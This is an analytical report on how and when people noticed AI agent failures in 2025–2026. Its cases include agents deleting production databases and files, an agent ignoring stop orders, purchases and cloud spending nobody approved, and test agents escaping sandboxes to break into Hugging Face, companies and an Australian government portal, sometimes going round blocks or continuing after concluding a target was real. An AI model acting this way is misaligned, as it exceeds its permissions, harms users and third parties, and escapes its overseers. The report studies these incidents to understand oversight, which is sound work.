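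If the agent had guessed right that the volume held only staging data, it would still have deleted something without permission, using a token meant for another job. Crane might have lost some test data and an afternoon, or he might have thought the agent had fixed the problem. He would have had little reason to write a post about it. The same unchecked guess can cause a failure that users notice at once, one that nobody notices, or no obvious harm, depending on what the command affects.

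Indie Hackers' *pocketos got me thinking about what my agents can actually delete* describes a real example of the quieter kind of failure, discovered because of PocketOS. After reading about the deletion, a developer at a two-person company tightened his agents' access by giving them tokens that expired quickly. His email-drafting agent then stopped trying to write to a logging table. It had been writing to that table for two months, and nobody had noticed because every write had succeeded.

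## Other deletions and an outage, 2025 to 2026

In the SaaStr and PocketOS cases, a company whose product was involved confirmed the main facts. Most other reported deletions have no such confirmation and rest on an account by the person who lost the data. Journalists have often done little more than repeat that account.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning. Late on 26 February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted the servers and the database behind the community's course platform. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev made the loss public in early March in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, an hour-by-hour timeline in his newsletter, alexeyondata.

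He was using Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems and records what it has built in a state file. Grigorev had a new laptop, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the existing platform as missing, and the agent started building a second copy. Grigorev stopped it when he saw a plan to create about a hundred items instead of the five or six he expected. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile fetched the old state file. The agent replaced the new state file with the old one, which listed the live platform, and Grigorev didn't notice. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, which removes everything listed in the state file, as a simpler way to finish the cleanup, and Grigorev let it go ahead.

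Fortune (2026) attributes the deletion to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. That mistake produced the duplicates, but the live platform was at risk only after the correct state file arrived.

In Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev said he noticed because he was half-watching the website. He refreshed the page and it wouldn't load. Amazon's control panel showed no database, and when he asked the agent where it was, the agent confirmed deleting it. His timeline puts the deletion at about 11 p.m., and he was looking for backups around then, so he probably noticed within minutes.

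Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because Amazon backed up the database every night at 2 a.m. But deleting the database had also deleted the backups. Nothing on the website could have shown this, and he found out quickly only because he needed a backup. If the agent had deleted only the backups, the courses would have kept running, and he might not have known for months.

Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see in his account, and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. The largest table he mentions came back with 1,943,200 rows. He is also the source for Amazon's part in the recovery, but he had little reason to invent a story in which he is at fault. He blames himself rather than the agent, which had initially advised him to keep his new project separate from the course platform.

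### Summer Yue's inbox, February 2026

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on getting AI systems to do what people intend. She ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a Mac mini at home and sent it instructions from her phone. In February 2026 she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from her personal inbox and to take no action until she told it to, but it started deleting emails without waiting.

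Yue was watching the agent when the problem began. In a screenshot that Willison describes, she asks it at 6:00 p.m. what it is doing, and by 6:03 she has told it to stop three times. The agent carried on, and according to Tom's Hardware, she ran to the computer and killed the processes there. The detection delay was therefore at most a few minutes, but she could not stop the agent remotely.

When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in at once, the software replaces the older parts with a summary, a process called compaction. Yue believes that the summary left out her instruction to wait. She had tested the same routine on a small "toy" inbox, where it worked well for weeks, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction. The missing instruction had no visible effect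 until the agent began to delete emails.

Yue made the incident public herself on X, in a post that had close to 10 million views by the time Ahmed (2026) published *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*. The evidence consists of her posts and screenshots, which nobody else appears to have confirmed. It is unclear how many emails she lost or whether she got them back. Ahmed quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling a conference in Barcelona that the agent had deleted Yue's entire inbox. But the agent's notes in the screenshot refer to clearing "old stuff", and Yue interrupted it, so it may well have deleted less.

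If Yue had put her phone away for the evening, she might have discovered the gap only when she searched for an old message.

### A live database mistaken for a scratch copy, July 2026

In late July 2026 a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Opus 5, working as a coding agent, had wiped his website's database within ten minutes. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the deletion to 28 July. The developer had connected the agent directly to the live database, hosted on Supabase, and let it run commands and fix problems on its own.

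The command that wiped the live database was `prisma migrate diff`, which sounds harmless because "diff" usually means a comparison. Prisma is a tool for changing a database's structure. For some comparisons it uses a "shadow database", a scratch copy in which it replays all earlier changes. Madden (2026) explains in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, on Prisma's own site, that the tool wipes the shadow database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. The agent had given the live database's address as that of the shadow database.

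Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, an article on the Russian site SecurityLab, that the reset hit all 22 tables, which held users, reviews and almost 130 entries about software tools. A few minutes into the work, after routine updates, the agent wrote that it had to stop and check for damage. It then wrote that it had destroyed the database, was at fault and had to tell the developer immediately.

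If Antipov's account is right, the developer learned of the deletion from a message the agent sent unprompted, which the SaaStr agent apparently never did. Madden, who relies on posts on X, writes instead that the developer watched every table turn up empty. Both accounts could be true, since the developer could have read the message and then checked the tables. Either way he found out quickly, although the widely repeated "ten minutes" is the length of the session up to the deletion, not the time he took to notice.

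Antipov recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other copies. It was a personal project, so the damage was limited. The whole story comes from his Reddit post. The AI Incident Database lists that post and two summaries by outsiders, one of which dates the deletion to early August, after Antipov had already written about it. Madden's explanation makes the story plausible, because it shows that one wrong address is enough to empty a database, but it does not independently confirm it. Madden was also promoting a new version of Prisma that has no shadow database.

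### 48,218 files, and other single posts

On 25 September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that Claude Code had allegedly deleted 48,218 files from a developer's live project in 103 seconds. The evidence for this case is the thinnest here, because the only source was a Reddit post that was no longer online when the article appeared. Readers cannot use the post to check the number of files, how the developer noticed, or whether the files were recovered. The 103 seconds measure how long the deletion took, so they don't show how quickly the developer noticed it.

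Three weeks later, TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* repeated the claim more firmly, without any new evidence. It dropped the word "allegedly" and stated that "nearly 50,000 files" had disappeared.

Similar posts appear regularly on forums, some with better evidence than others. In December 2025 a Reddit user posted *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac* after asking the agent to clean up packages in an old project. The post includes the command that Claude later identified from the log, which removes three project folders and then `~/`, the shorthand for the user's home folder. The command is more useful evidence than an agent's explanation of its motives, because a reader can see why running it would have deleted the user's files, but it doesn't prove that the log was genuine.

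Google's developer forum has two complaints of the same kind. In *Critical Bug Report*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity stopped a command that couldn't connect to a database, then found the database empty. The agent explained only when asked that it had deleted all the tables while trying to reset a password. The user had to recover a few active clients' information by hand.

In the other complaint, *Claude deleted my one week work!*, Saw_Moe quotes an agent admitting that a command meant to remove one folder had deleted the source code of a whole web app. The agent wrote that the command had been running for more than 16 minutes. If Saw_Moe learned of the problem from that message, the command had been deleting files all that time without the user noticing. A forum reply contained an apology and a promise of an internal investigation, but no confirmation of the cause.

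### The missing television season, October 2026

In mid-October 2026, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported, citing anonymous sources, that an AI agent had deleted the finished edit of the new season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The sources said the production company, Mastiff, had given the agent access to its server, and they estimated the loss at several hundred days of work. The season was due to air on the channel TV4 on 22 November.

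TV4 confirmed that the edit was gone and moved the premiere to 2027. The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* describes how the channel's position on the cause changed during the reporting. TV4 first said it knew nothing about any AI. Its program director, Mia Lindqvist, then denied that an agent acting on its own was responsible. Finally, TV4 announced that its investigation had found the cause to be "the human factor" at Mastiff, not AI. The channel's own news department had initially repeated the AI explanation, according to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră*.

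These statements leave a small possibility that an agent was involved, since giving an agent permission to delete files is also a human mistake, and Lindqvist also said that most production companies now use AI in their work. But TV4 explicitly ruled AI out as the cause, and Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous. The Tom's Hardware article *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* nevertheless opens by treating the agent's role as a fact, and speculates that its job was to manage files. Without a log or a named witness, it is safer not to count the loss of the season as an agent failure.

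Mastiff's staff could hardly have overlooked a missing season five weeks before the premiere. It is unclear from these reports when the files disappeared or who noticed first. The raw footage survived, so the editors can start again, but they cannot restore the edit because the backup had failed. Lindqvist called this the main problem.

### The Kiro outage and the two-month gap

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, the page where Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers see their cloud spending, had an outage of about 13 hours in one region in mainland China. The public first learned that an AI agent had been involved from the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, published on 19 or 20 February 2026, depending on the time zone.

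Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes to the system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The engineers had not required a second person's approval, which is normally necessary. Last Week in AWS, a newsletter often critical of the company, describes the action as a teardown in CloudFormation, Amazon's counterpart to Terraform. If that is correct, the command closely resembled the one that removed Grigorev's platform.

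There is little evidence that customers noticed the 13-hour outage. Amazon says it received no customer inquiries about it. Some customers may have found the page broken and waited until the next day to check their spending, and others may never have opened it. Amazon's engineers presumably knew within the 13 hours, since somebody had to restore the service, but neither the company nor the newspaper has described how they noticed.

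The length of the outage is a poor guide to how visible it was. A different AWS outage in October 2025 lasted 15 hours, only slightly longer, and disrupted Alexa, Snapchat, Fortnite and Venmo, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. Amazon blamed the October outage on a bug in its automation software. It was news at once because far more people depended on the services that failed.

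Any customers who noticed a problem in December had no way to tell what had caused it, because a page that fails to load looks the same whether an engineer, an ordinary script or an agent deleted the system behind it. The engineers who had given Kiro the task were much better placed to identify the cause, and Amazon wrote an internal postmortem. Someone inside the company may have connected the outage to Kiro the same day, but the public didn't learn of the connection for more than two months, and might never have if employees had not talked to a newspaper.

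Incident trackers handle this gap badly. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) gives 15 December as an approximate date and notes that an editor created the entry on 5 April. The OECD's *Amazon AWS Outages Linked to Autonomous AI Coding Tool* (2026) is dated 20 February, when the news broke, so anyone who took that as the date of the outage would conclude that the agent's role became public immediately. The OECD's summary also says that Kiro made "unauthorized changes", although the Financial Times reported that engineers allowed it to make changes.

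Amazon disputes the attribution. It confirmed the outage to Reuters and published a rebuttal blaming "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The company told the Financial Times that Kiro by default asks for permission before it acts, but that the engineer involved had "broader permissions than expected". It added that any developer tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem.

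Amazon and the newspaper disagree less than their language suggests. By calling the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", Amazon conceded that the engineers were using one. In its rebuttal, Amazon never addresses the claim that Kiro chose to delete the environment. Excessive permissions explain why such a command would work, but not why Kiro would choose it. The deletion seems to have required both the choice and the permission, as with the PocketOS token. Both sides have reasons to favor their own account, since Amazon sells Kiro and some of the employees who spoke to the newspaper were skeptical of the company's target that 80% of its developers use AI for coding every week. On the available evidence, Kiro probably did delete the environment, though nobody outside Amazon can check the postmortem.

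The Financial Times also reported an earlier disruption, which three employees linked to Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's coding assistants. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson then told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon, so the denial was about which division had the problem. The public still knows almost nothing about what broke.

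An outage of Amazon's shop in early March 2026 drew much more notice. More than 22,000 people reported problems to the tracking site Downdetector (Fortune, 2026), and customers could not check out or see prices. Amazon attributed the outage to "a software code deployment". Days later the Financial Times reported on an internal meeting about a series of incidents, some connected with "Gen-AI assisted changes".

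Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents had involved AI tools, and none had involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon did not say whether this was the outage that 22,000 people had reported. The incident would fall outside the definition of an agent failure, because a person carried out the change. But it would be even harder to attribute to AI than the Kiro outage, because the system's logs would probably show only commands under the engineer's name, and investigators would have to ask where the idea came from.

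## Purchases and bills that users had not approved

When an agent buys something without permission, the user's files and websites usually still work. People often notice the purchase anyway, because the shop and the bank or card company keep their own records of the payment and send the user their own messages about it.

### A dozen eggs for $31.43

In early February 2025, technology columnist Geoffrey Fowler was testing Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses its own web browser. In The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT’s new ‘agent’ manage my life* (2025), he describes asking it to find the cheapest dozen eggs available for delivery. He gave it his address and his logins for grocery delivery services, not realizing that the logins also gave it access to the credit cards saved in those accounts.

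Operator first found eggs for $5.99 on Mercato, a site with a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator tried Instacart instead, and Fowler walked away from his computer while it clicked around. A few minutes later, his credit card app alerted him to a purchase on Instacart.

The eggs cost $13.19, more than double the Mercato price. Delivery, service, priority and bag fees and a $3 tip brought the total to $31.43. Operator also reported the purchase in its own window, but only afterward, and gave the total as $19.68. Fowler suspects that the checkout page obscured some of the fees. He would presumably have seen Operator's message when he returned to his computer, but the card alert reached him first. He probably learned of the purchase within a few minutes, but the eggs were still delivered.

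OpenAI had said Operator would ask for confirmation before any "significant" or irreversible action, including a purchase. The company told Fowler that Operator had made a mistake and that it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". The word "occasionally" suggests that OpenAI knew of other missed confirmations, but it didn't say how many involved money. It also promised stricter confirmation requirements and better detection of ambiguous situations where the model should ask the user. The safeguard therefore seems to have depended at least partly on the model recognizing when it needed approval. Fowler had allowed Operator to fill a basket but not to pay, and his remark about adding eggs may have confused it.

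The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* lists Fowler's article as the only report of the purchase. But OpenAI accepted that its agent was at fault, so the evidence for the purchase is better than for most of the deletions users have described on Reddit.

### Why people often notice payments

A charge to the card triggers the card company's alert, so the alert works even if the company doesn't know an agent was involved and the agent reports nothing. Fowler's phone would have shown the purchase even if Operator had never mentioned the eggs. Card companies built these alerts mainly to catch thieves, but the alerts work just as well for catching purchases made by a user's own software.

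Users can also learn about a purchase from the shop, independently of the agent. Mint's *Personal AI agents are great*, a Wall Street Journal article, describes the experience of Annica Benning, who works in communications in San Francisco. After returning a swimsuit, she asked her agent, made by the startup Instinct, to suggest alternatives from the same site. The agent sent her a link to approve its choice. She says she never approved it, but she then received an email confirming that she had bought a bikini.

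Benning explained that the agent sends an approval link for anything it buys with a credit card. This purchase used store credit, which bypassed the approval step. It wouldn't have triggered a card alert either, because no card was charged. She found out from the shop's email, and by then she couldn't cancel the order.

Sometimes users find out from the agent itself. Benning's agent once wrote that it "went ahead and booked" a restaurant, although it had information that she had other plans that evening. She had the agent cancel the booking and ask the restaurant to waive its no-show fee of $50 a person, and the restaurant agreed.

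An agent can also commit its user to a deal without paying anything, which leaves no charge to trigger an alert. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?*, citing the New York Times, reports that the startup founder Sebastian Heyneman told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. It secured one for $30,000, which he couldn't afford. Știrile ProTV's *IA merge la cumpărături în locul nostru* describes the same case without naming him, and adds that the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs while its user was asleep. Neither report explains how he found out. The head of Tasklet, which makes the agent, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a prompt contains conflicting instructions.

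In September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's agent Muse handle the sale of a keyboard. According to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Muse accepted an offer, gave the buyer Robb's home address and later messaged "Yep, I'm here!" on his behalf. Robb learned of the agreement within a day, because the buyer had turned up outside his house late at night.

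### When an alert doesn't help

Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* recommends turning on real-time alerts for any account that an agent can use. Without an alert, Fowler would still have learned of the purchase from Operator's message and the carton of eggs delivered to his door. But if an agent buys a $9 digital font and doesn't mention it, nothing is delivered to the user's door, and without an alert they may not see the charge until the monthly statement, if they read it at all.

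Alerts are also easy to ignore. Someone who gets many a day may swipe one away, especially if it names a shop they use every week. An extra $6 on a grocery order the user asked for would look like a normal price increase.

Unwanted subscriptions are even harder to notice. While buying the eggs, Operator declined an offer of an Instacart membership. If it had accepted one with a free trial, the first charge might have come a month later, when Fowler was no longer thinking about the egg order, and from a company he knew he had an account with. After three or four charges, he might have assumed he had signed up himself.

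An alert can't reveal a bad choice in a purchase the user approved, because the charge is exactly what the user expects. Fowler came close to this problem when he asked Operator to find a cheaper internet plan. It reported one for $13 a month. He was paying $68, so he was suspicious and checked the browser window. The plan cost $13 less than his current one, and Operator had missed the minus sign. He would have had much less reason to check if Operator had been wrong by only $4.

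A poor choice of product can be even harder to notice, since the customer sees what the agent bought but usually not what it passed over. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes a mock online shop built to study which products agents choose and how their choices vary between models. The researchers control the whole shop, so they can see the alternatives that a real customer would miss.

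Sometimes even a careful customer could not tell whether the agent had followed instructions. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) proposes a test of whether a shop's website gives enough information to determine the full price, the return terms, the delivery date and the exact version of the product. If a site is vague about returns, an agent told to buy only returnable shoes has to guess, and the user may not find out whether it guessed right until they try to return the shoes.

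In a company, the person who receives the alert may not know what the agent was supposed to do. The University of Illinois' *Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cost Control Best Practices* describes a typical arrangement for cloud accounts, in which each account starts with a monthly budget of $500 and its owner gets an email when spending reaches 80% of that, or $400. Suppose a laboratory normally spends $340 a month and a student's agent leaves a machine running that adds $45. The total is $385, so no email goes out. Even if one did, the account's owner might assume that the student needed the machine.

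### The $6,531 cloud bill

Cloud companies charge for use by the hour or the second, so an agent can spend a lot without making an obvious purchase. In May 2026, an agent reportedly ran up a bill of $6,531.30 at AWS in about a day. It was preparing to scan DN42, a network where hobbyists practice the techniques that internet providers use to route traffic.

Lan Tian (2026) published the original account, *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, on 13 May. On 9 May, the agent had asked DN42's administrators to register it on the network. It said that its user wanted an index of DN42 and that its AWS key would expire the following week. The administrators told it to read the registration guide and ask its owner for permission.

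*An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post written with AI assistance, quotes more of Lan Tian's material. The owner gave permission, and the agent proposed hourly scans from five large AWS machines. The address range it wanted to scan contains about 2^120 addresses, far too many for any number of machines to cover. According to InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026), the agent also repeatedly reapplied its setup template, creating another copy of the machines each time. DN42's members estimated that the work could have run on a $5-a-month server.

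Those members may well have known about the spending before the owner did. The agent told them that its machines were already running and "consuming credits with each passing hour". By then they considered it malicious and had no wish to stop the spending. They quietly agreed to waste its owner's money by keeping it busy with pointless questions.

The owner shut the agent down after about 24 hours, writing that the cost was too high and that there were "much charges on card". InfoQ concludes that the owner learned of the problem from the card rather than from AWS. AWS's billing data can lag by up to 24 hours, and its budget alerts depend on that data, so an alert may arrive after most of the money is gone. Fowler learned of a single purchase from a card alert within minutes, while the DN42 agent's owner was charged at the end of a day of continuous spending.

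AWS does have a faster signal in CloudTrail, its activity log, which records the launch of a machine within minutes. Tobias Schmidt, an AWS consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends setting an alert for launches of large machines and blocking the most expensive types. Both have to be in place before the agent starts work.

The size of the bill is uncertain because no invoice has been made public. Lan Tian documented what the agent wrote to DN42, but the figure of $6,531.30 comes from an email sent on 10 May by someone claiming to be the agent's owner. That person was asking DN42's members for cryptocurrency donations to cover the bill, and so had an obvious reason to exaggerate it. The same person is the source for the claim that AWS later reduced the bill to $1,894, and a commenter on Hacker News wondered whether the whole affair was performance art.

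A large cloud bill doesn't by itself show whether an AI agent ran it up. InfoQ describes a three-person agency that normally paid AWS $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 for one day because thieves had stolen its access keys.

### Disputed purchases and split records

Fowler could easily tell that Operator had made the purchase, because he had left it looking for eggs minutes before the alert. If he had found the charge on a statement five weeks later, it would have looked like one of his own grocery orders. To trace it to Operator, he would have had to remember the test and look up the old session.

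Proving that an agent exceeded its instructions can be harder than proving that it made the purchase. Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one. The shop has an order from the user's account, the payment service has a charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy. All three records are accurate, but none of them connects the charge to the instruction. The shop never saw that instruction, and it accepted the order because the user had given the agent access to the account, perhaps weeks earlier.

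Luitel suggests giving each task a reference number that all three companies would store, tied to a signed record of what the user had allowed. The shop would check that record before taking payment, so the check could also block a purchase the user hadn't allowed. Google's Agent Payments Protocol provides some of this, including a record of the user's approved limits, but it doesn't settle who bears the loss or how long companies must keep the evidence. Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register with it and keep transaction records, according to Mondaq's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*. These records help once somebody questions a charge, but they don't alert users to charges they haven't noticed.

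*AI Agents and the Law*, a 2025 paper, argues that current practices "appear robust" against unwanted transactions, because an agent has to get past a login and a payment check on each site. These checks are a good defense against an agent that lacks the user's credentials, but Fowler had given Operator his logins, and Benning's agent could already spend her store credit.

US law gives users limited help. Mondaq explains that a transfer from a consumer's bank account counts as authorized if the consumer gave the agent the credentials, even if the agent went beyond its instructions. Credit card rules give customers more scope to dispute charges for goods they don't accept, and the shop usually bears the loss. American Express announced in April 2026 that it would cover eligible customers for errors by agents registered with the company.

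There appears to be no public count of disputed agent purchases for 2026. *Visa processed 106 million disputes last year* (Maruccia, 2026) gives a total for 2025 that was 35% higher than in 2019, but it covers disputes of every kind. Agent purchases would be hard to separate out because a shop may receive card details from an agent exactly as if a person had typed them (*I'm a payments expert*, TechRadar, June 2025). Registration should make purchases by participating agents easier to identify. Even then, a count of disputes would leave out anyone who returned an unwanted purchase instead of disputing it, and anyone who never noticed the charge.

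## Intrusions that the agents' developers learned of late

When an agent deletes a database or buys eggs, somebody soon notices the missing data or the charge. An agent that breaks into another organization's computers may leave everything in place. In July and August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found that agents they were testing had broken into outside organizations' systems. One victim discovered the intrusion on its own within days, but at least three others didn't know until the developer contacted them.

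These intrusions are a hard test for the strong form of the claim, that people almost always notice severe agent errors at once. The agents were not working for ordinary users, so only the developers' staff and the victims could have noticed.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. Between Saturday 11 July and Monday 13 July 2026, agents broke into some of its live systems. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents obtained passwords and other credentials, reached some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack computer systems, in an environment that should have had no open connection to the internet.

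Hugging Face discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's help. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the attack "earlier this week", largely with its own AI tools. If the week began on Monday, detection took two to four days. But Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, citing the Wall Street Journal, says Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it. If the attack ended on 13 July, Hugging Face must have noticed it on the first day. The company may have used "this week" loosely, or it may still have been removing the intruders on 15 July.

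This intrusion is a borderline case of a loud failure, since the delay may have been days and Hugging Face had tools that could detect intruders. Still, Hugging Face noticed the attack long before anyone knew the cause. It could tell that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not whose system it was. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

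OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, and on 17 July it asked whether the attack had affected its data. (*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the date as 16 July.) Neither company yet knew that OpenAI's agents were the attackers.

On 19 July, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. The activity came from the agents' attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which followed their attack on Hugging Face and played no part in it. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI told Hugging Face about the link that day and the public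 on 21 July.

Finding the source of the intrusion therefore took nine days from its start, or seven from its end. This depended partly on luck, since OpenAI was following up a different attack. But Hugging Face's investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server in their evidence, so they might have worked it out themselves.

### The warnings OpenAI had already seen

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble before July. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a shared software server to exchange messages with other agents, and found that some agents had reached the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged activity in the research network. The responders traced it to a cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

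Late on 4 July, the agents used the server so heavily that it became unavailable. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time the responders found that somebody had gained administrator control. They took the server offline, canceled the agents' credentials and blocked the routes they had identified. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents entered Hugging Face's systems four days later.

The outage was obvious, and OpenAI noticed it within a day. But the people in charge of incident response had not understood how extensively the agents were communicating or why it mattered. OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. It took nine days to detect the Hugging Face intrusion, but it had known for at least two weeks before the intrusion that agents in these tests were misusing its network.

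After connecting the two investigations, OpenAI blocked the test from running. By 23 July it had reportedly shut down all work using the family of research models mainly responsible, and it stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July.

### Anthropic's review of old tests

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check whether its own agents had ever got out of a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs. By the next day, Anthropic had found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations. It wrote to the organizations on 27 July and published its findings on 30 July.

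The models' task in the tests was to break into fictional companies. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left a connection open, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, its partner in the tests, had noticed. The earliest incidents happened on unspecified days in April, so Anthropic took somewhere between 85 and 114 days to detect them. The delay may have been much shorter for any later incidents.

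The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected anything. Anthropic was still trying to contact the third, although it writes elsewhere in its post that the affected organizations had not detected the activity, without excluding any of them. Two is the safer count, and *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (Chan, 2026) also gives that number.

The harm from these intrusions could have been visible. In the most serious incident, Claude Opus 4.7 extracted credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The registry's security system removed the package after about an hour, but Anthropic did not connect it to its model until the July review.

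Anthropic had the evidence in its records all along. In all four runs behind the most serious incident, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but continued anyway. In the third incident, an internal research model also concluded that its target was real, and stopped. That limited the damage, but the model told nobody, so Anthropic still had to find the incident in a transcript afterward.

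Anthropic accepts that it would have found the problem sooner if it had watched the logs as the tests ran or read the transcripts more thoroughly. The number of transcripts makes this difficult. The three incidents involved only six runs, or about one in 23,500, so a person opening a few transcripts at random would be very unlikely to find one of them. That rate is a poor guide to ordinary work, since the models were told to attack something in these tests.

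### The Medicare portal

OpenAI also reviewed its earlier training and tests after the Hugging Face attack. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, the review covered "billions" of agent runs. OpenAI found that in June an agent had gained access to non-public files behind the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website with figures on health spending.

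The agent's task was harmless. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying it had asked the model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions. The model should have used published statistics. When the site blocked its access to some information, the model got around the restriction, retrieved internal files and wrote files to the server.

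Most reports date the intrusion into the Australian health department's website to 18 June. Information Age gives 19 June, between about 4 and 5 a.m. in eastern Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States. WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives 18 July, which is probably a mistake, since OpenAI says June.

OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, Australian time, 54 days after it happened. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* dates the discovery to 11 August, which may be the same day in American time. OpenAI waited until 10 September to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the site. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI could have sent a provisional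 warning while it checked the facts. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei* relays a Guardian Australia report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister on 1 September without the subject coming up.

The warning came in an email to an address where the public can report security problems. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day. Its staff first saw the message on the afternoon of 11 September, almost 36 hours after it arrived, and confirmed the weakness in the site on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September, Australian time.

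The delay that newspapers quoted most was 84 days, as in Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. That figure counts from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email. Measured in a single time zone, the delay was just under 83 days. Only the first 54 of those days were a detection delay, when apparently nobody knew about the intrusion. OpenAI knew about it for the other 29 days, but the victim didn't.

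Officials had read the email, but Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, said the government had not been confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI briefed officials on 22 September. In the email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its later public statement listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. OpenAI maintained that it had found no sign that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

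The government's systems had not detected the intrusion, and Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that an official investigation would examine why. Services Australia learned of the harm and its cause from the same email, whereas Hugging Face knew about the harm for days without knowing the cause. Amazon's engineers must have known about the Kiro outage within hours, but even the developer did not know about the Medicare intrusion for almost eight weeks.

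The lasting damage seems to have been small. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information "not particularly sensitive" and said it had since become public. The government closed the portal, moved its data to more secure systems and began examining whether anyone had broken the law. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, OpenAI apologized for both the unauthorized access and its response to it. The company repeated the admission before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

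If the server had held patients' files, the intrusion might have been just as hard to notice, because researchers could still have downloaded their spending tables.

### Comparing the delays

A Gemini model, made by Google, entered the systems of three companies in May 2026, and the intrusions were confirmed in September. Based on the months alone, the gap was between 93 and 152 days. Google or the companies may have known much earlier than September, so the case doesn't show whether anyone noticed the intrusions at the time.

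The table gives each delay in days from the start of the intrusion. The Medicare dates are Australian.

| Intrusion | Agents acted | Anyone first noticed | Developer recognized its agents' role | Developer told the victim | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 11–15 July (0–4 days) | 20 July (9 days) | 20 July (9 days) | Attack: 16 July (5 days); cause: 21 July (10 days) |
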